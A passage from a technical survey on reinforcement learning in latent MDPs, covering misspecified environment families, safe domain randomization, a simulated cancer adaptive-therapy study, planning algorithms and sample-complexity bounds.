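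The member of the family that the agent settles on may call for the wrong policy. Suppose the risky option gives a reward with probability 0.99 in the good environment, 0.4 in the bad one and 0.8 in reality, so the agent should keep taking it. The divergence from reality is 0.43 for the good environment and 0.33 for the bad one, even though 0.8 is closer to 0.99 than to 0.4. A zero is sixty times as likely in the bad environment, so it takes four or five rewards to offset the evidence from one zero, and in reality there are only four rewards per zero on average. In a long episode, the agent eventually becomes nearly certain that the environment is bad, switches permanently to the safe option and loses an average of 0.3 at every later step.

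The belief can also concentrate on one member when no member fits better than the others. If braking causes a skid half the time, the robot's two floors, with skid probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, predict the data equally well. Each braking then moves the log odds up or down by 2.2 with equal probability. More than two thirds of the time, the robot gives one of the floors a weight of at least 0.998 after 25 brakings, and chance determines which one.

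The best-fitting member also depends on the policy, because the policy determines which outcomes the agent sees. If a floor grips well under gentle braking but not hard braking, a robot that brakes gently becomes certain that the floor is dry. It gets no sign of its mistake until it has to brake hard.

Chen and colleagues exclude all of this by assuming that the real environment is in the family. They note that engineers usually calibrate a simulator against the real system before randomizing it, so that the randomized versions can cover the real one. The simulation lemma shows what happens if they only come close. If some member m is within ε of reality at every state and action, the gap in reality is at most

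$$\mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi)+\varepsilon H(H+1)$$

Without the separation condition, the paper's bound grows roughly as √H. The added term grows no faster than that only if ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/H^(3/2). For a thousand steps, this means an ε of about 0.00003, ignoring constants.

### A small error that breaks a hard limit

A small enough model error is harmless to the average reward, as the simulation lemma suggests, but it may not be harmless when there is a limit the agent must never exceed. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that maximise reward while keeping an expected total cost, such as the cost of collisions, within a budget. Later costs and rewards count less, by a factor of γ per step.

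In its counterexample, the agent makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. In every simulator, action A leads to the costly state with probability ½ + ε and action B with probability ½. In reality both probabilities are higher by ε. The budget is exactly the cost of action A in the simulators:

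$$d=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac12+\varepsilon\Big)$$

Domain randomization selects action A, which gives more reward and just fits the budget in simulation. In reality, action A exceeds the budget by εγ/(1 − γ), and only action B is safe. No choice of weights helps, because the simulators are all the same. The failure occurs for every positive ε up to 1/4.

The excess shrinks with ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the real cost is 49.70 and the budget is 49.60. The example therefore shows that a policy chosen at the edge of a limit has no room for error, not that accurate simulators lead to disaster. Lowering the training budget by εγ/(1 − γ) would lead to action B, but requires knowing ε.

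Averaging is also a problem because a policy can meet the average limit with zero cost in nine simulators and ten times the budget in the tenth.

The remedy proposed by As and colleagues penalizes the agent for uncertainty during training. At every step, several randomized simulators predict the next state, and the method adds λ times the variance of their predictions to the cost. The policy then avoids situations where the predictions differ. The researchers prove that the real cost stays within the budget if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the real model error and some policy still meets the budget with the penalty included.

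The variance measures how much the simulators disagree, which may not match the error they share. In the counterexample, the predictions vary only because the transitions are random, and they vary almost equally for both actions. Only one value of λ makes the agent always choose action B. With a smaller λ, the agent still takes action A some of the time, and with a larger λ, no policy fits the budget.

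The method did better on hardware than this example might suggest. As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested each one on real machines, with five trials on a remote-controlled race car or ten on a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines, while the penalised policies stayed within it. On the car, the penalised policy also earned more reward, because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the target. The robot performed about as well with the penalty as without it. Most of these policies were memoryless, so they became safer by acting cautiously rather than by identifying the machine.

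### Too few training environments

A designer may also train on a limited sample of environments, such as simulators built from measurements at a few sites. If a fifth of all sites are good in the safe-or-risky problem, a random sample of ten has an 11% chance of containing no good site. A policy trained on such a sample never tests the risky option.

The bound for wrong weights doesn't help when the environments vary continuously, because the total variation distance between a finite sample and a continuous distribution is always 1. Xie and colleagues prove two other bounds for a policy that is optimal on N sampled environments.

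One of these bounds requires no assumption about how the environments resemble each other, and it grows with the number of possible histories. A history-dependent policy can use each history to identify a particular training environment and memorise what to do there. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, there are about 700,000 histories, and the bound is uninformative until the sample contains about 18 million environments.

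The other bound assumes that a policy's value varies smoothly with the environment's parameters. By the simulation lemma, this holds if the models vary smoothly. The bound then doesn't depend on the number of histories, and for N environments and d ≥ 3 parameters, the error falls roughly as 1/N^(1/d). Halving the error takes about 16 times as many environments with four parameters and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

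Memorising also explains why the agent in Ghosh and colleagues' clothing experiment repeated wrong guesses, since it had never needed to recover from a mistake during training. A simulator that produces a new environment for every episode largely removes this problem, but the sampled environments must still include some like the real one.

### Cancer treatment with hidden patient parameters

Xie and colleagues tested several of these errors in a simulation of metastatic prostate cancer. Continuous treatment with the drug abiraterone kills the cells that respond to it and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition. In *adaptive therapy*, the doctor pauses treatment so that responsive cells survive and hold back the resistant ones. A small clinical trial used a rule called AT50, which pauses treatment when PSA, a blood marker, falls below half its starting value and resumes treatment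 when PSA returns to the starting value.

The hidden environment is the patient, whose initial numbers of both cell types, growth rate and strength of competition are unknown. The doctor sees only PSA relative to its starting value and decides each month, for up to 65 months, whether to treat. The reward is the number of months before the tumour grows to 20% above its original size. The policies are recurrent neural networks that act on the PSA history.

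The researchers trained one policy on the fitted model with exact PSA readings, a second with random errors of up to about 20% in the readings, and a third with shifts in the disease. To create the shifts, they drew 32 variations of the growth and competition parameters. Each month, the patient follows a variation picked at random or, with a set probability, one picked by an adversary that tries to shorten the time to progression. They set this probability to 25% when training the third policy in the table.

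| Mean months before progression, 1,000 simulated patients | Fitted model only | With PSA errors | Against shifts | AT50 | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model, exact PSA | 50.35 | 45.94 | 48.77 | 29.58 | 15.81 |
| PSA errors up to about 20% | 32.96 | 44.49 | 38.65 | 16.46 | 15.81 |
| Random monthly shifts | 45.74 | 47.15 | 53.31 | 19.04 | 16.11 |
| Adversary picks 25% of months | 39.12 | 40.91 | 46.57 | 17.92 | 15.68 |
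| Adversary picks every month | 17.46 | 18.80 | 23.26 | 11.65 | 12.72 |

PSA errors cost the policy trained on the fitted model more than 17 months, although the patients were the same. The share of patients who did more than three months worse than under continuous treatment rose from 0.2% to 14.4%. Training against shifts gave up only 1.58 months in the fitted model and gained more than seven under random or occasional adverse shifts. It also helped somewhat against PSA errors, which this policy never met in training. (It did better under random shifts than in the fitted model because the variations strengthen competition on average.)

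These figures come from simulation, and every test used the same disease equations as training. The experiment shows robustness to wrong parameters and readings, but not to a kind of resistance that the equations leave out. The advantage over AT50 also depends on counting tumour growth during a treatment break as progression. If only growth under treatment counts, AT50 reaches 52.60 months, while a trained policy and a rule that withholds the drug whenever the trial's safety rule permits it both reach 53.79.

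### What the remedies cost

Several remedies can be compared on the example in which the risky option actually gives a reward with probability 0.8. All the agents below start with equal weights over their family and have ten steps.

| Agent's assumptions | Always pays | Never pays | Pays with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option always or never pays | 10 | 4.5 | 6.34 |
| The same, plus an environment with probability 0.8 | 10 | 4.5 | 7.46 |
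| Payoff probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 7.37 |
| Payoff probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with tempered updates | 10 | 4 | 7.86 |

Adding the missing environment helps because a single payoff then rules out only the bad environment, and later zeros no longer matter. The addition appears to have no downside here, but the designer had to know what was missing. Each addition also takes weight from the other environments and weakens the guarantee for equal weights, which contains a factor of M. In the cancer study, widening the range of simulated patients barely changed the result. The policy trained on the wide range reached 48.59 months on the 32 patients fitted to clinical data, compared with 48.43 for a policy trained on variations of those same patients. But PSA errors reduced the wide-range policy's result to 26.85 months, since widening the range of patients doesn't prepare a policy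 for wrong readings.

Adding noise to each model keeps a single zero from being conclusive. The agent with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives up on the risky option only when zeros outnumber payoffs. In the two original environments, it loses nothing at equal weights, but it does lose when the good environment has a lower weight, because noisy evidence is less useful. At a weight of 0.1, an agent that treats a single trial as conclusive would still test the risky option. The agent with noisy models never tests it, and has a gap of 5 if the option always gives a payoff. In the cancer study, training with PSA errors lost 4.4 months when the readings were exact and gained 11.5 months when they were not.

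A *tempered* update raises each outcome's probability to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it into the belief. With a power of ½, an outcome that is nine times as likely in one environment as in another changes the odds between them by a factor of three instead of nine. In the table, the tempered agent chooses at each step what an ordinary optimal agent with the same belief would choose. It usually gives up only when zeros outnumber payoffs by two, so it uses a second trial on an option that never pays. If the models are right, a power of ½ doubles the number of observations needed to identify the environment. Tempering doesn't help when the models give an outcome zero probability, because zero to any positive power is still zero. It also requires an explicit belief, which a recurrent network like the one in the cancer study doesn't compute.

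With a robust margin, each environment can vary within a set around its model, and the agent plans for the worst case in that set. This protects against errors the designer hasn't identified individually, if they fall within the margin. If the margin is too wide, the agent stops taking useful risks. For example, if the margin allowed the payoff probability in the good environment to be as low as 0.5, the risky option would never look better than the safe one, and the agent would never test it. A margin that allows the environment to change at every step also removes some of the value of learning, as in a robust MDP.

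Xie and colleagues found that the best margin depended on how large the shifts were. Training with an adversary in control 10% of the time worked best when shifts were random or rarely adverse, and 50% worked best when at least half of the months were adverse. All the margins they tried lost between 1.58 and 2.22 months in the fitted model. They recommend training with an adversary by default and adding PSA errors where these are a concern, but they report no policy trained against both.

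## Finding the policy in practice: planning, simulation training and learning the family

The guarantee for equal weights assumes that the best history-dependent policy is already available. A designer who knows every environment model can try to compute that policy, and one who has only a simulator will usually train a neural network instead. If the environments are unknown, the agent has to learn them from experience, which in the worst case takes more episodes than any robot could run.

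### Why exact planning is hard

Every outcome can lead to a new belief, so the number of beliefs can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Kwon and colleagues cite a proof by Steimle, Kaufman and Denton that computing an exact optimal policy for a latent MDP is *PSPACE-hard*. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A fast algorithm for latent MDPs would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, which almost nobody expects. Even finding the best memoryless policy is *NP-hard*.

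These are worst cases, and many families are much easier. The braking robot's belief depends only on the number of skids minus the number of clean stops, so at most 21 different beliefs can occur in its first ten brakings.

When the beliefs are too numerous to list, *point-based value iteration* computes plans for a selected set of them. It stores each plan with its value in every environment. A plan's value at any other belief is the average of these values, weighted by that belief, so the agent can pick the best stored plan for its current belief. Kwon and colleagues show that with a spacing of ε_d between the selected beliefs, the policy's value over H steps is at most ε_d H² below the optimum, and the running time grows as 1/ε_d raised to a power proportional to M, the number of environments. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 over ten steps, the spacing has to be 0.001. A full grid then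 has 1,001 points for two environments and about 3 × 10²¹ for ten.

*QMDP*, a shortcut that needs less computation, solves each environment separately and then chooses the action with the highest value averaged over the belief. This in effect assumes that the environment will become known after the next step. Kwon and colleagues used QMDP in their experiments, where it performed well on randomly generated families. It fails when the agent has to give up reward to gain information. Suppose the safe option in the ten-step safe-or-risky problem gives a reward of 0.51 instead of 0.5. At equal weights, QMDP values the risky option at (10 + 4.59)/2 = 7.295 and the safe one at (9.51 + 5.1)/2 = 7.305. It chooses the safe option, gains no information, and faces the same comparison at the next step, so it never tries the risky option, just like a planner that uses the averaged MDP.

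One might expect planning to be easy when the environments are far apart, since the agent soon knows where it is. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues analyse an algorithm built on this idea. For the first W steps it plans over complete histories. After that it picks the most likely environment and follows that environment's own best policy. If any two environments differ by at least δ in total variation at every state and action, and the total reward is at most 1, the time needed for a loss of at most ε is about

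$$(SA)^{2\log(M/\varepsilon)/\delta^2}$$

times a polynomial, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For the braking robot's two floors and an error of 1%, W is about 17, as calculated earlier. With ten states and two actions, that already means some 10²² histories, so the belief grid with its thousand points is by far the better choice. The formula becomes attractive only if M is large and a handful of steps settles the question.

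Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that little improvement is possible in general. Even for separated environments, approximating the optimal value in polynomial time would imply P = NP. Under a stronger conjecture about how hard logic puzzles are to solve, the exponent in the planning time must be nearly as large as theirs. Longer episodes don't reduce the planning time, though they can make learning much easier.

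### Improving a memoryless policy one step at a time

Many designers settle for a memoryless policy and a method that usually finds a good one. In one such method, *coordinate ascent dynamic programming* (CADP), Su and Petrik reweight the environments for each state and time step.

CADP starts with any memoryless policy π and works forwards through the episode, computing the probability p_{t,m}(s) that the environment is m *and* the agent is in state s at step t:

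$$p_{1,m}(s) = w_m\,\nu_m(s), \qquad p_{t+1,m}(s') = \sum_s p_{t,m}(s)\,T_m(s'\mid s,\pi_t(s))$$

It then works backwards from the last step and replaces the action in every state by

$$\pi_t(s) \leftarrow \arg\max_a \sum_m p_{t,m}(s)\,Q_{t,m}(s,a)$$

where Q_{t,m}(s,a) is the expected reward in environment m from taking action a now and following the updated policy afterwards. The algorithm repeats both passes until the average value stops rising.

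No round can make the policy worse, because when the rules for all other time steps stay fixed, the average value is linear in the action probabilities at step t, and the algorithm picks the best action there. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so the algorithm must stop, though the number of rounds could be exponential in principle. In the one experiment where Su and Petrik compared three starting policies, the returns were essentially the same from the third round on.

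CADP can stop at a policy that isn't the best memoryless one, because an improvement may require two changes at once. In the example with a safe payoff of 0.51, suppose the state includes the last reward, so that a memoryless policy can react to a test, and CADP starts from the policy that always plays safe. Changing only the first action to the risky option lowers the average from 5.1 to 5.09, since the agent goes back to playing safe even after a payoff of 1. Changing only the reaction to a payoff of 1 has no effect, since the agent never sees one. Making both changes gives 7.295, but CADP considers them separately and can stop at 5.1. A random starting policy avoids this problem here because it visits the state after a payoff of 1, where all the probability is on the good environment.

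Su and Petrik ran CADP on equally weighted training models and tested the policies on fresh samples. They compared it with the averaged MDP and with a method by Steimle and colleagues that keeps the starting weights at every step. They also compared it with QMDP, with a form of posterior sampling, and with POMCP, a planner that simulates possible futures from the current belief. The table gives results for a swimmer in a river with 100 sampled training models and a pest-control problem with 1,000, both over 50 steps.

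| Method | Return, river | Minutes | Return, pests | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADP | 204 | 0.29 | −361 | 69.7 |
| Starting weights at every step | 203 | 0.08 | −542 | 33.7 |
| Averaged MDP | 201 | 0.05 | −704 | 27.6 |
| Posterior sampling | 167 | 0.07 | −1761 | 28.1 |
| QMDP | 190 | 712 | no result in 900 minutes | – |
| POMCP | 58 | 68 | no result in 900 minutes | – |
| Knows the model | 210 | – | −168 | – |

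The last three methods before the bottom row use the history, yet all of them earned less than memoryless policies in the river problem. Memory can't lower the best attainable return, so the shortfall must come from the approximations. A designer with a few minutes of computing time may be better off with a well-optimised simple policy than with a poor approximation to the ideal one. A history-based method came out ahead in only one of the five test problems, inventory management, where posterior sampling earned 327 and CADP earned 323.

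### Training a network in a simulator

Training in simulation avoids computing beliefs. For each episode, the simulator draws an environment m with probability q_m and keeps it fixed. A *recurrent* neural network chooses the actions. At every step, it combines its latest observation with its *hidden state*, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step, and produces an action and a new hidden state. After the episode, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions from high-reward episodes become more likely.

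The average return over many such episodes is

$$\sum_m q_m\,V_m(\pi)$$

which is the objective of a latent MDP with starting weights q. Nobody has to tell the network about Bayes' rule. If its hidden state can store enough of the history and training finds the true optimum, its average value will equal that of the Bayes-optimal policy. The network does need access to the evidence. In the safe-or-risky problem only the reward distinguishes the environments, so a network that receives the state but not the last reward can't learn to test.

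In practice, training may stop well short of the optimum, and it can get stuck for the same reason as CADP. Trying the risky option helps little until the network has learned to react to the result, and it has few chances to learn this if it rarely tries the option.

### The environments sampled and the weights optimised

Since the sampling frequencies act as starting weights, any change to the sampling also changes the policy that training aims for. This happens when an algorithm favours hard environments or ones the agent solves about half the time. It may be what the designer wants, for example to reduce the largest gap. If not, the designer can correct for it by *importance weighting*, which multiplies each episode's return by w_m/q_m:

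$$\sum_m q_m\,\frac{w_m}{q_m}\,V_m(\pi) = \sum_m w_m\,V_m(\pi)$$

The simulator draws environments from q, but training now optimises the policy for w. The training algorithm can use m in this correction because m is available in the simulator, but the policy must still act without it.

In the clinic example, one patient in twenty responds to the drug. If the designer trains on responders and non-responders equally often without the correction, the network learns to try the drug on everyone, the same mistake as planning with equal weights. The correction multiplies the weight of each responder episode by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and that of each non-responder episode by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The optimal policy is then to give the standard treatment, even though half of the training episodes involve responders.

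With perfect training the choice of q wouldn't matter, provided every environment in the family has some chance of being drawn. In a finite run it affects how noisy the training signal is. Suppose the designer fixes the share of episodes from each environment in advance, and returns in environment m have a standard deviation of σ_m. An estimate of the weighted average from N episodes then has a variance of

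$$\frac1N\sum_m \frac{w_m^2\,\sigma_m^2}{q_m}$$

This is smallest when q_m is proportional to w_m σ_m. For example, suppose the objective gives equal weight to a dry floor with a standard deviation of 1 and a wet floor with a standard deviation of 10. The best split then puts ten out of every eleven episodes on the wet floor. That gives a variance of 30.25/N, compared with 50.5/N for equal sampling, so the designer needs 40% fewer episodes for the same precision.

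The correction works badly when the simulator draws a floor much less often than the objective's weight for it. If the objective gives a floor a weight of 0.5 but the simulator draws it in only 2% of episodes, a thousand episodes include about twenty on that floor, and each counts 25 times. One lucky run among the twenty can then push the network the wrong way. If the simulator never draws the floor, the correction can't help, because there are no episodes to reweight.

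### What trained networks do with their memory

Car makers face a small version of this problem when they damp vibrations in a powertrain, the parts that carry force from the motor to the body of the car. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2025), in *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression*, explicitly describe it as a latent MDP. At the start of each simulated episode, they draw the masses of the actuator and the vehicle body uniformly from within 50% of their nominal values. The policy is a recurrent network that receives the body's distance from its target position but not the masses. A conventional controller, designed for the nominal masses, supplies a basic control signal, and the network adds a correction.

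After 300 four-second training episodes, the combination was compared with the network trained alone and with the conventional controller alone. Lower numbers mean smaller tracking errors.

| Simulated powertrain | Network and controller | Network alone | Controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal masses, no play between the parts | 0.75 | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Both masses at their minimum | 0.79 | 1.74 | 3.33 |
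| Both masses at their maximum | 1.55 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

The conventional controller performs best when its model is exact, but it nearly becomes unstable when both masses are small. The network alone avoids this near-instability but damps the vibration poorly in every case. Yonezawa and colleagues attribute this partly to incomplete training, since 300 episodes are very few for a network trained from scratch. The objective was the same with and without the controller, so the comparison shows how far a trained policy can be from the optimum for its own weights over the possible environments.

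They also replaced the recurrent network with a memoryless one of the same size. Noticeable vibration then remained in the test with both masses at their minimum. This is only one test case, and it doesn't isolate the benefit of identifying the masses, because memory may also have helped the network estimate the motion of parts it can't observe. All the tests were simulations.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, examined the hidden states of such networks. They trained policies on several video games and on mazes the agent sees only in part, using two very different training methods and three types of recurrent network. Each policy repeated the same task for several episodes without clearing its memory. Once the policy had adapted, its hidden state settled into a loop that it repeated every episode. When the researchers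 disturbed the hidden state or the agent's position, the hidden state soon returned to the loop. In untrained networks, small disturbances grew instead.

This resembles a belief that has stopped changing. After the agent has identified its environment, it mainly needs to track its place in the task, and a stable loop can do that while ignoring irrelevant variation. But the loop is weak evidence that the network computes anything like a Bayesian belief. Li and colleagues attribute the repetition partly to the regular resets, which repeatedly give the network nearly the same observations. An agent that had settled on the wrong environment could also produce a stable loop. Showing that a network behaves optimally would require comparing its choices with the Bayes-optimal ones in a problem small enough to solve exactly, such as the safe-or-risky problem.

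### A lock that reveals nothing

So far the designer has known the family or at least had a simulator for it. Kwon and colleagues study an agent that knows neither the models nor which environment produced each episode. They prove that some families can't be learned to within ε of the optimum in fewer than about

$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. The environments in their proof are as simple as possible, with no randomness in the transitions.

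A lock with a three-digit code illustrates the proof. The three environments have equal weights, and the agent enters three digits in each episode. After each of the first two digits, the lock either stays active or shuts off until the next episode.

| Environment | First digit | Second digit | Third digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong digit kills the lock | Wrong digit kills the lock | Right digit pays 1 |
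| 2 | Any digit keeps it live | Right digit kills the lock | Never pays |
| 3 | Right digit kills the lock | Wrong digit kills the lock | Never pays |

The first digit kills the lock in exactly one of the three environments, which is environment 3 if the digit is right and environment 1 if it is wrong. The second digit then kills it in exactly one of the remaining two. For every code, the agent therefore sees the lock go dead after the first digit a third of the time and after the second digit another third of the time, so a code with two right digits looks the same to it as a code with none.

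The agent can only try whole codes, of which there are 1,000. Even the right code pays only when environment 1 comes up. The agent has to enter a code twelve times without success before it can reject it with 99% confidence, so the search can take 12,000 episodes. Every further digit, with its own additional environment, multiplies the number of codes by ten. (In the full proof, the agent selects each "digit" through a series of moves between states, which is how S enters the formula.)

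The disguise depends on the equal weights. If environment 1 has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, the lock goes dead in 25% of episodes after a right first digit and in 50% after a wrong one. The agent can then find the first digit by counting how often the lock goes dead, and then the second, so the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits. Unequal weights don't always make the problem easier, though. Suppose a fourth environment, in which the lock never goes dead and never gives a reward, has a weight of 0.5, and the first three share the rest equally. Every digit then makes the lock go dead in one sixth of all episodes, which restores the disguise.

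To include ε in the bound, Kwon and colleagues replace the prize with a reward given with probability 1/2. In environment 1, the right code raises that probability by ε. As written, this doesn't quite prove the theorem. Environment 1 has a weight of only 1/M, so finding the code raises the average reward by ε/M, and an agent that never looks for it is already within ε of the optimum. Raising the probability by 2Mε instead repairs the argument for ε up to 1/(4M). This change may weaken the bound by a factor of M, which is negligible next to the exponential.

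### Revealing the environment afterwards

The lock becomes easy if somebody tells the agent after each episode which environment it was in. In environment 1, the step at which the lock went dead shows which digit was wrong. The agent needs at most 27 episodes in that environment to find the code, or about 81 episodes in total on average.

Kwon and colleagues prove that this holds for every latent MDP. Their algorithm keeps a separate model of each environment and updates the right one once the agent learns which environment it was in. To encourage exploration, it adds a reward bonus for state–action pairs that the agent has rarely tried in a given environment. The agent must plan as if it will not see this bonus during the episode, because the bonus differs between environments. Seeing it would reveal the environment, and the planner would rely on information that the agent won't have. With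 a large enough bonus, the modified model overestimates the value of every policy, and the agent either does as well as predicted or visits pairs it needs to learn about.

Over K episodes, the total regret compared with the planner's policy for the true models is at most about

$$HS\sqrt{MAHK}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The average regret per episode therefore falls to ε after H³S²MA/ε² episodes. For ten environments, a hundred states, four actions and twenty steps, with the constants set to 1, this is 3.2 × 10⁹/ε². The lower bound without the answer is about 10¹⁶/ε². The agent still acts without knowing its environment in both cases, so the difference is entirely in how fast it can learn the models. In practice the answer may come from a later diagnosis, or from a technician who measures the floor after the robot has left.

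### How long an episode has to be

If the agent is never told which environment it was in, it may still be able to infer this from the completed episode. Kwon and colleagues show that the same regret bound then holds if the environments differ by at least δ for every state and action and the episodes are long enough. The required length grows as 1/δ⁴ but only logarithmically with the number of states. Earlier methods needed episodes long enough to try every action in every state several times.

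This result also requires a very accurate first guess at the models. With a hundred states and δ = 0.5, every transition distribution in the guess has to be within about 0.00009 of the true one. The theorem therefore only shows how to refine a model that is already very accurate. Kwon and colleagues propose a separate procedure for the first guess. It estimates how likely short sequences of outcomes are after short histories, then groups these predictions by environment. The procedure needs further assumptions, including a known policy that reaches every state in every environment. In a test with three environments, seven states and two actions, they used a million four-step episodes followed by 5,000 longer ones. The procedure failed when δ was below 0.2.

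Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues later removed the need for a first guess and found almost exactly how long an episode has to be. Their algorithm considers every family of models that fits the data well and chooses the one that promises the highest reward, together with its best policy. It accepts only policies under which the agent could identify its environment from the early part of the episode. It then explores, adds the new episode to the data and repeats. If total rewards are at most 1, the number of episodes is about M²S⁴A²H⁴/ε², provided that H is at least of the order of

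$$\frac{\log\big(MS/(\varepsilon\delta)\big)}{\delta^2}$$

No algorithm can learn from a polynomial number of episodes if the episode length H is much below log(M/ε)/δ², which is also roughly the time the agent needs to identify its environment. For ten environments, a hundred states, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this lower threshold is about 18 steps if its constant is 1, while the sufficient length is about 400 steps with the theorem's constant of 10.

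The lower threshold is surprising, because any two environments are easy to tell apart given enough time. The proof starts from a family that is hard to learn, such as the lock, and adds a coloured light that flashes at every step. It splits each environment into many versions with different colour probabilities, so that any two versions differ by at least δ. It chooses these probabilities so that the versions of environment 1, taken together, produce almost the same sequences of colours as the versions of environment 2. In a short episode, the colours therefore give the agent hardly any information about which original environment it is in, and so about the lock's code, even though the individual versions are separated.

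In some families, every N-step history is possible in only one environment, so it identifies that environment with certainty. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues show that episodes of 2N steps are then enough for efficient learning, and that much shorter episodes are not. With ten actions and N = 10, 20-step episodes are enough, but the researchers construct a family with 15-step episodes that takes on the order of 10,000 episodes to learn.

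### Learning without separation

Without separation, the lower bound is exponential in the number of environments, M, but it doesn't rule out efficient learning when M is small. In 2021 Kwon and colleagues could prove this only for deterministic environments. If two of these environments respond differently to the same action in the same state, observing the outcome rules out at least one of them. This can happen at most M − 1 times in an episode, so an agent can explore all combinations of states and remaining environments in about H(SA)^M episodes, times a polynomial in M.

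Random transitions make this much harder, because one surprising outcome no longer rules out an environment. Earlier algorithms for general latent MDPs needed a number of episodes exponential in the horizon H. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm that avoids this exponential dependence for a constant number M of environments, without assuming anything about how they differ. For fixed M and H above 2M, the algorithm's sample complexity matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors.

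The analysis concerns how much the data from one policy reveal about another. In an ordinary MDP, this depends on whether the first policy visits the same state–action pairs as the second. In a latent MDP, it depends on which combinations of pairs the first policy visits within an episode. For example, an even mix of dry and wet floors can produce the same overall skid rate as a floor that causes a skid half the time, so the agent must brake at least twice in the same episode to distinguish them. With more environments the agent may need longer combinations, but Kwon, Mannor and colleagues show that combinations of up to 2M − 1 pairs are enough for M environments. With two environments, ten states and two actions, there are 20³ = 8,000 ordered triples, compared with about 10³⁰ action sequences in an episode of a hundred steps.

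Their algorithm keeps all candidate families that fit the data and looks for a policy for which two of them predict clearly different episodes. It then collects data with exploration policies built from segments of the policies found so far, sometimes forcing a particular action, and discards the candidates that no longer fit. Once no two remaining candidates predict clearly different episodes for any policy, the agent can plan with any of them. The result limits the number of episodes but not the computing time, and searching over all candidate families and all history-dependent policies is impractical beyond very small problems.

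### Environments with a small weight

An agent that learns from real episodes can't choose how often it meets each environment. If environment m has a weight of w_m, about w_m K of K episodes take place in it. Suppose the agent finds out after each episode which environment it was in, and its error in an environment falls to about 1/√n after n episodes there, ignoring constants. Reaching an error of ε in environment m then takes about 1/(w_m ε²) episodes in total, or about 5,000 for a weight of 0.02 and ε = 0.1.

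If only the weighted average matters, the agent can afford a larger error in a rare environment, since that error counts only w_m times. The total error after K episodes is about

$$\sum_m w_m\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_m K}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_m \sqrt{w_m}$$

The last sum is largest, at √M, when all the weights are equal. With 50 equally likely environments, the average error therefore reaches ε after 50/ε² episodes. If one environment has a weight of 0.9 and the other 49 share the remaining 0.1 equally, the average error reaches ε after 10/ε² episodes. But reaching an error of ε in each of the 49 rare environments takes 490/ε² episodes, almost ten times as many as under equal weights.
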